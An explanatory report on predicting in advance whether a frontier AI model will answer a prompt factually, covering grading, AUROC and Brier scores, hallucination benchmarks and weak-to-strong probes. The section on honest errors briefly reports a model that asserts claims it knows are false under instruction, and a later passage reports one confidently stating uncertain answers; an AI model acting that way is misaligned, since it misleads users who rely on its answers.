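# Predicting in advance which prompts a frontier AI model can answer factually, as a basis for safe deployment

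## What does it mean to predict whether a model will answer factually?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write fluently even when its facts are wrong. One proposed safeguard is to estimate, before the model answers a question, how likely it is to be right, and to let it answer only when the estimate is high enough. *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction*, a paper on the website of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes the goal as predicting whether frontier models (the most capable of their day) can give a factual response to a given prompt.

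Suppose a publisher of travel guides provides its editors with a chatbot, and an editor asks, "Who designed Halifax Town Hall in West Yorkshire?" Before the chatbot answers, a small program built from its marks on several thousand earlier questions estimates a 0.62 chance that it will answer correctly. Because this is below the publisher's cut-off of 0.85, the system runs a web search and passes the pages it finds to the chatbot along with the question. If the estimate had been 0.93, the editor would have received the chatbot's answer from memory.

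The text the editor typed is the *prompt*, and the chatbot is the *target model*. The small program is the *predictor*, which some papers call an assessor, a rejector or a confidence estimator. The web search is the *fallback*, but a refusal, a stronger model or a person could also serve as one. A *factual answer* is one that agrees with the accepted answer to a question that has one. Charles Barry designed the hall, so "Charles Barry" is factual and "George Gilbert Scott" is not. Questions of taste have no accepted answer. People dispute the answers to some other questions, and for those the predictor reflects whatever the graders decided.

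The prediction concerns honest errors, where the target model lacks the fact or garbles it, rather than deliberate deception. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 model is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert claims it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low. A predictor built from quiz results could easily rate such a prompt as likely to get a factual answer, because the model has the fact. Harmful requests are also a separate problem, because a correct answer to one may be dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, likewise covers hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, in a separate section from deception and dangerous requests.

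### Making the labels

To train a predictor, developers collect questions with known answers, run the target model on each one and grade its responses. They label each prompt 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predictors, uses *vᵢ* for the label of prompt *i* and *xᵢ* for the information available about that prompt. The predictor is a function *a* that takes *xᵢ* and returns an estimate of the probability of a correct answer, P(*vᵢ* = 1 | *xᵢ*).

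Grading a response takes some judgment. A word-for-word comparison with the reference answer would fail "It was Sir Charles Barry, in the 1850s". In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) used a looser test, which passes any response that contains the reference answer, and checked it against human judgments. That test would still wrongly pass "Edward Barry, not Charles Barry". More recent evaluations tend to use another AI model as the grader. For AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Choosing between "incorrect" and "partial" can be hard, as with a reply that names only Edward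 Barry, who finished the hall after the death of his father, Charles.

Chance also affects the labels. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, asks a model each of these questions once, and by default runs reasoning models at a setting that leaves some randomness in the wording. If a model would get a question right six times in ten, whether its label is 1 or 0 depends on chance. This randomness averages out over thousands of prompts, but it still limits how well any predictor can score against single-run labels.

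Anyone measuring whether a model answers factually must also decide how to score "I don't know". Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining, which encourages overconfidence when developers train towards them. Their benchmark subtracts points for wrong answers and neither rewards nor penalizes abstentions. The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on questions it must answer from memory, and so gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. The newer model scores higher on correct answers alone, but slightly lower once incorrect answers are subtracted.

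How abstentions are labelled also determines what a predictor's score means. If they are labelled 0, the score estimates the chance of a correct answer, which is the usual meaning and the one in the Halifax example. A developer who worries mainly about misleading people might prefer to predict the chance of a *wrong* answer, and would then count an abstention as harmless. For some questions, the labels need to be reversed. Tomani and colleagues give the example "What color iPhone did Einstein use?", where naming any colour is a failure and "I don't know" is a good reply.

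Labels apply only to the model whose answers they describe. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that training a predictor therefore ordinarily requires a new record of successes and failures for each model. They avoided collecting these records themselves by reusing question-by-question results that others had published for 38 openly available models and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A company that replaces its chatbot every few months has to collect a new record each time or trust that the old one still applies.

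### Before the answer, and with what access

Prediction in the strict sense happens before the target model generates any output. Pacchiardi and colleagues require this in their benchmark, where predictors may not use the target model's output. They argue that this saves computation on prompts where the model would predictably fail, and that it protects the predictor from manipulation, since a persuasive wrong answer cannot affect a predictor that never receives it.

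The alternative is to check a finished answer, which Tomani and colleagues did in several ways. One measure adds up how improbable each word fragment was, given the prompt and the fragments before it, so that a reply made of unlikely choices counts as uncertain. They also measured semantic entropy by having the model answer the same question several times and grouping the replies by meaning. Entropy is low if five replies all name Charles Barry and high if they name five different architects. These checks can use more information than a predictor because they have the answer itself, but they require the model to generate at least one full answer and sometimes several. This takes more computation with reasoning models, which, as OpenAI describes them, can produce a long internal chain of thought before they reply. An operator can use both methods, first screening prompts with a predictor and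 then checking the answers to those that pass.

Predictors also differ in how much access they need to the target model. Some use only the text of the prompt. Others use the target model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes internally as it processes the prompt. PredictaBoard allows activations because the target model can compute them without generating any of its reply. They are available to the model's developer and to anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights, but a customer who uses a closed model over the internet normally gets little besides text. PredictaBoard's baseline predictors don't use activations, so the same design works regardless of the target model's internal structure.

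### Scoring the predictor

A predictor should rank prompts the model is likely to answer factually above those it is likely to fail on. Its scores should also match the model's actual success rate, so that among prompts scored 0.8, the model answers about 80% factually. A predictor can have one of these properties without the other. The table gives invented scores from two predictors for the same target model on six prompts.

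| Prompt | Target model's answer | Label | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Correct | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| In which year did the Suez Canal open? | Correct | 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Who designed Halifax Town Hall? | Wrong | 0 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| What is the melting point of gallium? | Correct | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Who captained Hungary's water polo team in 1948? | Wrong | 0 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
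| How many people lived in Hebden Bridge in 1931? | Wrong | 0 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The usual measure of ordering is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correctly answered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect order gives 1. The three successes and three failures here make nine pairs, and the success has the higher score in eight of them. The exception is gallium, which scores below Halifax. Both predictors put the prompts in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 8/9, or 0.89.

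For comparison, Tomani and colleagues tested versions of Meta's open Llama 2 models that had been trained on human feedback. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.69 across their question sets, while counting hedging words such as "perhaps" reached 0.53, barely better than chance. Both methods check finished answers, and the results are old for this field, but they give some idea of what middling and useless scores look like.

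*Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and what happens: of the prompts that score 0.8, the target model should answer 80% correctly. Predictor B fails badly. Its scores average 0.95 and the target model got half the prompts right. Predictor A averages about 0.55, which is close. (Six prompts are far too few to judge calibration properly. In practice one needs a good number of prompts at each level of score.)

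The Brier score picks up the difference. It is the average squared gap between score and label:

BS = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*(*xᵢ*) − *vᵢ*)²

A perfect Brier score is 0. For the Halifax question, predictor A's squared error is 0.62², or 0.38, and predictor B's is 0.96², or 0.92. Over all six prompts, A's Brier score is 0.12 and B's is 0.44. A predictor that gave every prompt 0.5 would score 0.25, so B does worse than that even though its ordering of the prompts is excellent.

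At the publisher's cut-off of 0.85, the chatbot answers two questions with predictor A and gets both right. With predictor B it answers all six and gets three wrong. A cut-off of 0.97 would make B select the same two prompts as A. Because B ranks the prompts well, a simple conversion from its scores to observed success rates would also correct most of the error, but finding that conversion takes graded prompts of the same kind that the system will meet in use. The predictor that gives 0.5 to everything is perfectly calibrated on this table, but no conversion can fix it, because it gives the prompts about Canberra and Hebden Bridge the same score.

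Brier scores also depend on how often the target model succeeds, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out. If the model is right half the time, a predictor that always states that average gets 0.25. If the model is right 90% of the time, the same kind of predictor gets 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Brier scores therefore tend to improve as target models improve, even if prediction does not. AUROC does not have this problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues also offer a rescaled Brier score, due to Winkler, on which always stating the average gets 0 and perfect prediction gets 1.

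A measure of the predictor alone can't show whether a model and its predictor work well together, because a model that failed every time would be perfectly predictable. In an example from PredictaBoard, one model answers 66% of questions correctly and its predictor has a Brier score of 0.132, where lower is better. Another model answers 50% correctly and its predictor scores 0.029. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the second pair because its operator can let more prompts through while keeping errors under a fixed limit. They show this trade-off with an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the remaining prompts against the share rejected.

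### How often leading models are wrong

The best models make far fewer factual errors than those of a year ago, but they still make many. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, dated October 2026, tests models without search or other tools. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The net score ranges from −100 to 100, which suggests that it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If so, Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%, which means roughly one in eight of its full answers was false.

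Artificial Analysis calculates a model's hallucination rate from only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, so each gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all the questions. Fable 5.2's rate is over half (12 of 21). A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

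Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, frontier models had net scores only slightly above 0, which means they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. In a later ranking on the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 with 67% correct, which implies about 24% wrong. The current version drops questions that had become too easy, so the fall from 24% to 12% wrong answers partly reflects a different set of questions, though most models score lower on the new set.

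None of these rates reflects everyday use, because the questions are deliberately hard. OpenAI instead reruns ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error and counts the responses that contain any error. GPT-6 Astra gives substantially fewer such responses than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary traffic.

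Web search helps models answer factually, though the evidence predates the current models. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) relays figures that Mashable took from OpenAI's documents in December 2025. They put the hallucination rate at 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, with a lower rate for GPT-5.2 when browsing was switched on. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also reports a benefit from search tools. Search is therefore a sensible fallback for the travel publisher, though it adds some delay.

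The remaining errors are hard to spot from the outside. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its Claude Opus 5 model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work by Carlini (2024) in which people only marginally beat chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. An editor who knows that a chatbot gets 12% of hard questions wrong still cannot tell whether a question about Halifax Town Hall is one of them.

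## How does predicting success on one prompt differ from predicting it across tasks?

Claude Fable 5.2's 79% on AA-Omniscience is a score for a whole set of questions, but the travel publisher has to decide about one question at a time. Estimates for a set and for a single question are related, though people make them in different ways and use them for different decisions.

Let *p(x)* be the chance that the target model answers prompt *x* correctly. If it would get the Halifax question right in six runs out of ten, *p(x)* is 0.6. A *task* is a collection of prompts of one kind, such as a benchmark, or all the questions that editors ask about museums. The model's success rate on the task is the average of *p(x)* over its prompts:

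*P* = Σ *w(x)* *p(x)*

Here *w(x)* is the share of the task's prompts that are *x*. Prompt-level prediction estimates *p(x)*, and task-level prediction estimates *P*.

The same model can have very different success rates depending on the mix of easy and hard questions it gets. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark score as the model's success rate at each level of difficulty, averaged over the benchmark's mix of levels. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of easy questions right and 40% of hard ones. On a benchmark where 80% of the questions are easy, it scores 84%. If editors look up easy facts themselves, so that only 30% of the questions they send to the chatbot are easy, its success rate with them is 56.5%.

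Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 popular benchmarks and compared each benchmark with an even spread from easiest to hardest. Ten were far from even, meaning that their questions would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to be evenly spread. An even spread is only a default for when the real prompts are unknown. An operator with a log of real prompts can reweight a benchmark's results to match them.

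Both *p(x)* and *P* also depend on how the operator runs the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that frontier models do better on seven hard benchmarks when they can use more computation to answer, although the gains vary a lot between benchmarks.

### What an average hides

Three imaginary chatbots each answer 80% of a task's questions correctly. The table shows how well the best possible predictor, one that knows *p(x)* exactly, would do with each.

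| Chatbot | Chance of success, *p(x)* | Best Brier score | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly unreliable | 0.8 on every question | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Mixed | 0.95 on three-quarters of questions, 0.35 on the rest | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| All or nothing | 1 on 80% of questions, 0 on the rest | 0 | 1 |

A perfect predictor could block every error from the all-or-nothing chatbot and still let 80% of the questions through. It would not help with the evenly unreliable chatbot, because every question is equally risky. Withholding half of the answers would leave the other half just as likely to be wrong.

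A standard identity for variances explains the Brier scores:

*P*(1 − *P*) = average of *p(x)*(1 − *p(x)*) + variance of *p(x)*

The left side is 0.16 for all three chatbots, which is the Brier score from always predicting the average success rate. The first term on the right is the randomness between runs of the same prompt, which limits every predictor. The second term, the variance of *p(x)*, measures how much the chance of success differs between prompts, which a prompt-level predictor can use. For the mixed chatbot, the two terms are about 0.09 and 0.07.

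Real models' success rates seem to vary a lot between prompts. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) covers 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 91,573 problems. Its predictor judged whether an answer was correct using only the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem, usually just one, and reached an AUROC of 0.873. These are reasoning problems and the model is old, so the figure may not carry over to factual recall in current models. A new prompt also has no earlier attempts, so a predictor has to estimate the model's chance of success from other information.

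### Which decisions need which estimate

Of 1,000 museum questions, the chatbot will get about 1,000 × (1 − *P*) wrong, however its errors are distributed. A publisher can therefore use *P* alone to make many decisions, such as whether to offer the chatbot for museum questions or how many fact-checkers to hire, but not to decide which answers the fact-checkers should look at. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, point out that a model's average accuracy has an AUROC of 0.5 as a predictor for single prompts.

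Choosing between several models falls between predicting success on one prompt and predicting it across tasks. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions of seven types, in English, Korean and Hindi, to 14 recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee ran each question twice on every model and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. The best single model got 245 questions right, and 29 of the questions it missed were answered correctly by at least one other model. Assigning one model to each type of question recovered 21 of those 29. Lee picked the assignments and scored them on the same questions, so 21 is probably an overestimate. Still, a company that only wants to send each question to a suitable model may need little more than task-level estimates.

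No model was right both times on the remaining 20 questions. Switching models doesn't reliably help with these, and a system that should decline them or run a search has to identify each of them.

### Forecasting a task's score

Developers often want to know how well a model will do before they have trained it. They train a series of small models, measure how performance improves with training computation, and extend the curve. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives an example with three steps:

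1. For each of 17 tasks, fit a curve from training computation to how improbable the model finds the right answers.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve from that improbability to accuracy on the task.
3. Average the 17 predicted accuracies and rescale the result to CORE, a score for a wider set of tasks.

For a larger model that had played no part in the fitting, this gave a CORE score of 0.3837. The actual score was 0.3865.

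The larger model belonged to the same family as the small ones, which makes forecasting easier. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows training computation closely under such controlled conditions, but that forecasts of task performance have generally been much noisier than forecasts of a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, can change its scores substantially without changing the computation spent on initial training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that only a minority of curves for task performance extrapolate reliably.

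Customers of closed models usually can't make this kind of forecast. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) assembled a record of 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training computation for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed 2026 system in the sample.

Customers can, however, see how a model did on other benchmarks. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fits a line through the results of 34 frontier models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. Although the correlation is 0.72, the 95% prediction interval is about 16 points either way. For a model that scores 70% on SWE-bench Verified, the line predicts 82% on GPQA Diamond, with an interval from 66% to 98%.

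Researchers can even forecast a model's score on a benchmark that nobody has built yet. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers. For each score, an AI model described what the test questions were like, where they came from, how the researchers prompted the tested model and how they graded it. The descriptions left out the dataset's name and all results. Park and colleagues then asked other models to predict each score from its description, on a scale from 0 to 100.

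GPT-5 did best, with forecasts for papers from 2025 that were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for guessing the overall average every time. It did about equally well on papers from 2023 and 2024, which suggests it wasn't just recalling published results. In a small comparison, seven PhD students made 20 forecasts each and were off by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average.

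GPT-5 was better at judging which of two tasks was harder than at predicting exact scores. Given two parts of the same dataset, tested in the same way, it picked the harder part well above half the time, and more often when the real gap was large. Park and colleagues therefore suggest using such forecasts to choose which benchmarks to build first, but still running the benchmarks. A publisher could use forecasts similarly. If the forecast for questions about English civic buildings is 75%, the true rate could easily be 60% or 90%, so the publisher should test the chatbot on a sample before relying on it.

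### How far one task predicts another

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that does well on a few tasks in a field will do about as well on the rest. The study used 316 tasks built from 31 datasets and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

The datasets were tables on subjects such as health surveys, flight delays and bank marketing. Ren and colleagues turned each row into text and asked the model a yes-or-no question about a missing column, for example whether the person described has diabetes. They used the probability the model gave to "yes" as its risk score. Each dataset came with one column that people normally want to predict, which made 31 tasks. For another 285 tasks, they hid a different column and asked the model to predict it from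 the others.

These are probabilistic prediction tasks. Two people with identical survey answers can differ in whether they have diabetes, so even a perfect model would get some rows wrong, whereas a factual question such as "Who designed Halifax Town Hall?" has one right answer. The results show how performance can vary within a field, but the percentages don't apply directly to factual questions.

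Ren and colleagues used AUROC to score the language models themselves, measuring how well their risk scores ranked, for example, people with diabetes above people without. GPT-4o-mini's median AUROC was 0.72, but it scored above 0.9 on some tasks and no better than chance on others. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variance in its AUROC, and differences between tasks on the same dataset accounted for the other 81%. For Llama, differences between datasets accounted for 13%. A model's success at predicting one column of a health survey is therefore weak evidence that it will predict another column well.

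Some columns are harder to predict for any method. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues divided each score by that of XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning program trained on the correct answers. The dataset then explained 53% of the variance in the adjusted scores for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for Llama. So the models do have stronger and weaker subjects once task difficulty is accounted for. Users, however, still get the models' unadjusted performance.

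Could anything predict the score on a new task without correct answers to check against? Ren and colleagues compared several signals:

- **Self-rated skill.** They described the task to the model and asked it to predict its own AUROC, or to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 1. For the smaller models these ratings had no correlation with performance. GPT-4o's ratings had some, but they were a weaker guide than its actual predictions.
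- **Performance on other columns.** This was a poor guide for every model, as one would expect when scores vary so much within a dataset.
- **Spread of the risk scores.** This was the best single signal for all four models. On the 31 original tasks, the standard deviation of the risk scores explained about 60% of the variance in GPT-4o's performance and 27% of Llama's.

The spread of a model's scores helps predict how well it will do on a task because a model that doesn't know what to look for tends to give nearly every row the same score. When Ren and colleagues kept only the tasks where GPT-4o-mini's scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, its average AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.84. Among other clear exceptions, the model did poorly on some tasks with widely spread scores, so they recommend the measure for screening tasks and not as a substitute for testing on labelled data. The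 measure also has no obvious counterpart for factual questions, because it relies on asking the same yes-or-no question about every row, as with a health survey, while questions about different buildings have different answers.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether, on each task, a model's more extreme risk scores, those near 0 or 1, were more often right. The AUROC for using extremeness to separate right from wrong predictions ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9, and it was highest on the tasks where the model did well overall. If factual questions behave similarly, a model's confidence is least useful in the fields where it makes the most mistakes.

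### Matching a prompt's demands to a model's abilities

One way to join the levels is to describe prompts and models on the same scale. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*. The chance of success is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

The probability of a correct answer is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises towards 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. Sun and colleagues used this formula for their difficulty estimates. Its drawback for prediction is that a new question's difficulty, *b*, is unknown until several models have attempted the question.

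Zhou and colleagues replaced the single difficulty score with 18 *demands*, which an AI model can rate from the text of a new prompt. Eleven are general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five are areas of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the prompt is and how much material it contains. A written rubric for each demand defines levels from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o used these rubrics to rate 16,108 prompts from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of a five-person panel.

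Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models on these prompts. For each demand, they plotted each model's success rate against the demand level and defined its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. One small version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical problem from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales. Typical problems from the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of Olympiad mathematics problems, have demands of around 4 or even 5. Comparing abilities with demands suggests that the model should do well on GSM8K and badly on OlymMATH Hard. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard.

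To predict success on single prompts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models. Each predictor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and used the 18 demands plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. For comparison, they trained a Llama model to predict success from the question text. The AUROCs are averages weighted toward the more accurate target models.

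| Prompts in the test | Predictor using demands | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings offer no advantage in ranking familiar prompts, but they do better on new ones. The probabilities they produced were also close to the observed success rates, with an average gap of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. An operator can therefore estimate the success rate on a batch of prompts by averaging the predictions, but can't recover the individual predictions from that average.

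The drop on new benchmarks varied by model. In a preprint of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. They attribute this partly to a shortage of prompts hard enough to make strong models fail. Current models are far stronger than o1, so the shortage would be worse for them unless someone adds harder prompts.

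Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same work, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting when GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B succeed. That figure seems to come from the AUROCs for these models on familiar tasks (0.88 and 0.87), which don't measure the percentage of predictions that are right.

Demand ratings have a more basic limit for factual questions, because two equally specialised facts will get the same rating even if the model has learned only one of them. Among the 18 demands, knowledge of the social sciences was the least useful for separating successes from failures.

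### How pooling tasks inflates a predictor's score

A predictor can score well on a mixture of tasks without distinguishing any two prompts in the same task. Suppose the publisher's chatbot correctly answers 90 of 100 test questions about well-known buildings and 30 of 100 about village history. The predictor recognises the kind of question and outputs the success rate for that kind, 0.9 or 0.3.

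For the AUROC, the 120 correct answers and 80 wrong ones make 9,600 pairs, and a tie earns half credit.

| Correct answer about | Wrong answer about | Pairs | Scores | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Villages | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | 0.9 against 0.3 | 6,300 |
| Buildings | Buildings | 90 × 10 = 900 | Tied at 0.9 | 450 |
| Villages | Villages | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | Tied at 0.3 | 1,050 |
| Villages | Buildings | 30 × 10 = 300 | 0.3 against 0.9 | 0 |

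The total credit is 7,800 out of 9,600, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. But within each kind of question every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The problem doesn't show up in the other usual measures either. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, since the chatbot correctly answers 90% of the prompts scored 0.9 and 30% of those scored 0.3. Its Brier score is 0.15, well below the 0.24 it would get by always predicting the overall average of 0.6. But with the publisher's cut-off of 0.85, the chatbot answers every question about buildings from memory. "Who designed Halifax Town Hall?" gets a score of 0.9, and the editor receives the wrong architect. All the village questions go to web search, including the 30 that the chatbot would have got right. A written rule to search for anything about villages would have produced exactly the same result.

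*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two kinds of comparison:

AUROC = (*N*ₛ*A*ₛ + *N*ₔ*A*ₔ) / (*N*ₛ + *N*ₔ)

*N*ₛ is the number of pairs from the same group and *A*ₛ is the AUROC on those pairs, while *N*ₔ and *A*ₔ are the equivalents for pairs from different groups. The publisher's test has 3,000 same-group pairs, with an AUROC of 0.5, and 6,600 different-group pairs, with an AUROC of 0.95. As the number of groups grows, same-group pairs become a smaller share of the total, so their AUROC has less effect on the pooled figure.

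A predictor can score well across tasks without distinguishing between prompts within any one task. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, studied 5,230 problems from 17 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to do multi-step work. Assigning every problem the average difficulty of its benchmark gave an AUROC of 0.806, even though this method can't rank problems within a benchmark. Assigning every problem the same difficulty still gave 0.715. The results came from 497 agents of differing ability, so part of both scores came from telling strong agents from weak ones.

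Pooling benchmarks probably also raises the AUROC of the predictor based on demand ratings, which Zhou and colleagues report as 0.88. GPT-4o's accuracy on their 20 benchmarks ranged from 27% to 99%. If the benchmarks were all the same size, a predictor using only GPT-4o's average accuracy on each would have an AUROC of about 0.81. Much of the 0.88 may therefore come from identifying which benchmark a prompt resembles. This is still useful to an operator whose prompts are as varied as the benchmarks, but less useful to a publisher whose editors all ask about old buildings.

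The same thing happens when researchers pool repeated attempts at many problems. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses "task" for a single problem that an agent attempts several times. A predictor that used only the agent's failure rate on each problem reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945, but 0.5 among attempts at the same problem. That is a serious weakness in a program meant to stop a failing attempt midway, but it is unavoidable for a predictor that runs before the model answers, because every attempt at a prompt starts from the same text.

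The relevant test for prompt-level prediction is whether the predictor can rank prompts within one task. A developer can check this by calculating the AUROC separately for each task and by comparing the pooled AUROC with that of a predictor that uses only the task averages. The developer can also test the predictor on whole tasks left out of training, since a predictor (including a probe on a model's activations) may have learned only to recognise the datasets it was trained on. Krsteski and Meyer removed the differences between benchmarks before training their predictor. The rank correlation between its predicted difficulties and the real ones was 0.40, and it fell to 0.23 on benchmarks left out of training.

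## Can a smaller model predict what a frontier model will get right?

The travel publisher gets only text from its chatbot, so it can't use the chatbot's activations to predict errors. But it can download a small open model and use that model's activations instead. The small model only has to represent the question in a way that helps separate what the chatbot gets right from what it gets wrong, so it can be useful even if it can't name the architect of Halifax Town Hall.

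Yukai Yang, Tracy Zhu, Marco Morucci and Tim Rudner introduced this method in *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction*, which they presented at three NeurIPS 2024 workshops. They reported that smaller, weaker models can predict "with high accuracy" whether a frontier model will answer factually. The same four researchers later tested the method much more widely and reached a more cautious view in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2026).

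### From graded answers to a score

The method has four steps:

1. Collect the target model's graded answers to a set of questions, labelled 1 or 0.
2. Pass each question, without any answer, through the small open model. The network computes a long list of numbers for every word fragment (4,096 of them in Llama3-8b). Averaging these lists, or keeping only the last one, gives a single list for the whole question, called its *embedding*.
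3. Train a probe to predict the labels from the embeddings. The small model itself does not change.
4. For a new question, compute the embedding and apply the probe.

A typical probe is logistic regression, which gives each number in the embedding a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

*a(x)* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h(x)* + *b*)))

Here *h(x)* is the embedding of question *x*, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Only the first step requires the target model. After that, each new question takes one pass through the small model, which doesn't have to generate any text.

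Using the embedding instead of the small model's own answer makes sense because a model's internal representations can contain more information than its written answers show. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the representations of models with as few as 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) could be used to predict the quality scores that a much stronger model gave to finished answers, even though small models write poor evaluations. Large and small models also share some of the same uncertainty. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) found a strong correlation between their uncertainty about the next word fragment.

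The embedding of the Halifax question might reflect that the question asks for an architect and that the building is in a fairly small English town. If the chatbot got many similar questions wrong in the training set, the probe will give this one a low score.

### How well it works

Zhu and colleagues tested whether fifteen open models could predict which questions two target models, treated as black boxes, would answer correctly on six benchmarks. Predictions based on embeddings from Llama3-8b, one of the smaller predictors, had an AUROC of 0.834 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.643 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

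The gap between those two figures matters a lot in practice. Suppose a chatbot would answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the operator sets the cut-off so that 720 of those correct answers get through. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the results are roughly as follows.

| Predictor | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Share of answers that are wrong |
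|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| AUROC 0.643 | 720 | 155 | 18% |
| AUROC 0.834 | 720 | 93 | 11% |

A predictor as good as the one for TriviaQA would stop more than half of the errors. A predictor as weak as the one for MMLU would withhold 80 correct answers to stop 45 wrong ones.

Zhu and colleagues report that selecting questions by score raised the target models' accuracy by up to 17.9%. This was the best result among many combinations of benchmark, target and predictor, and any such gain depends on how many questions the system withholds.

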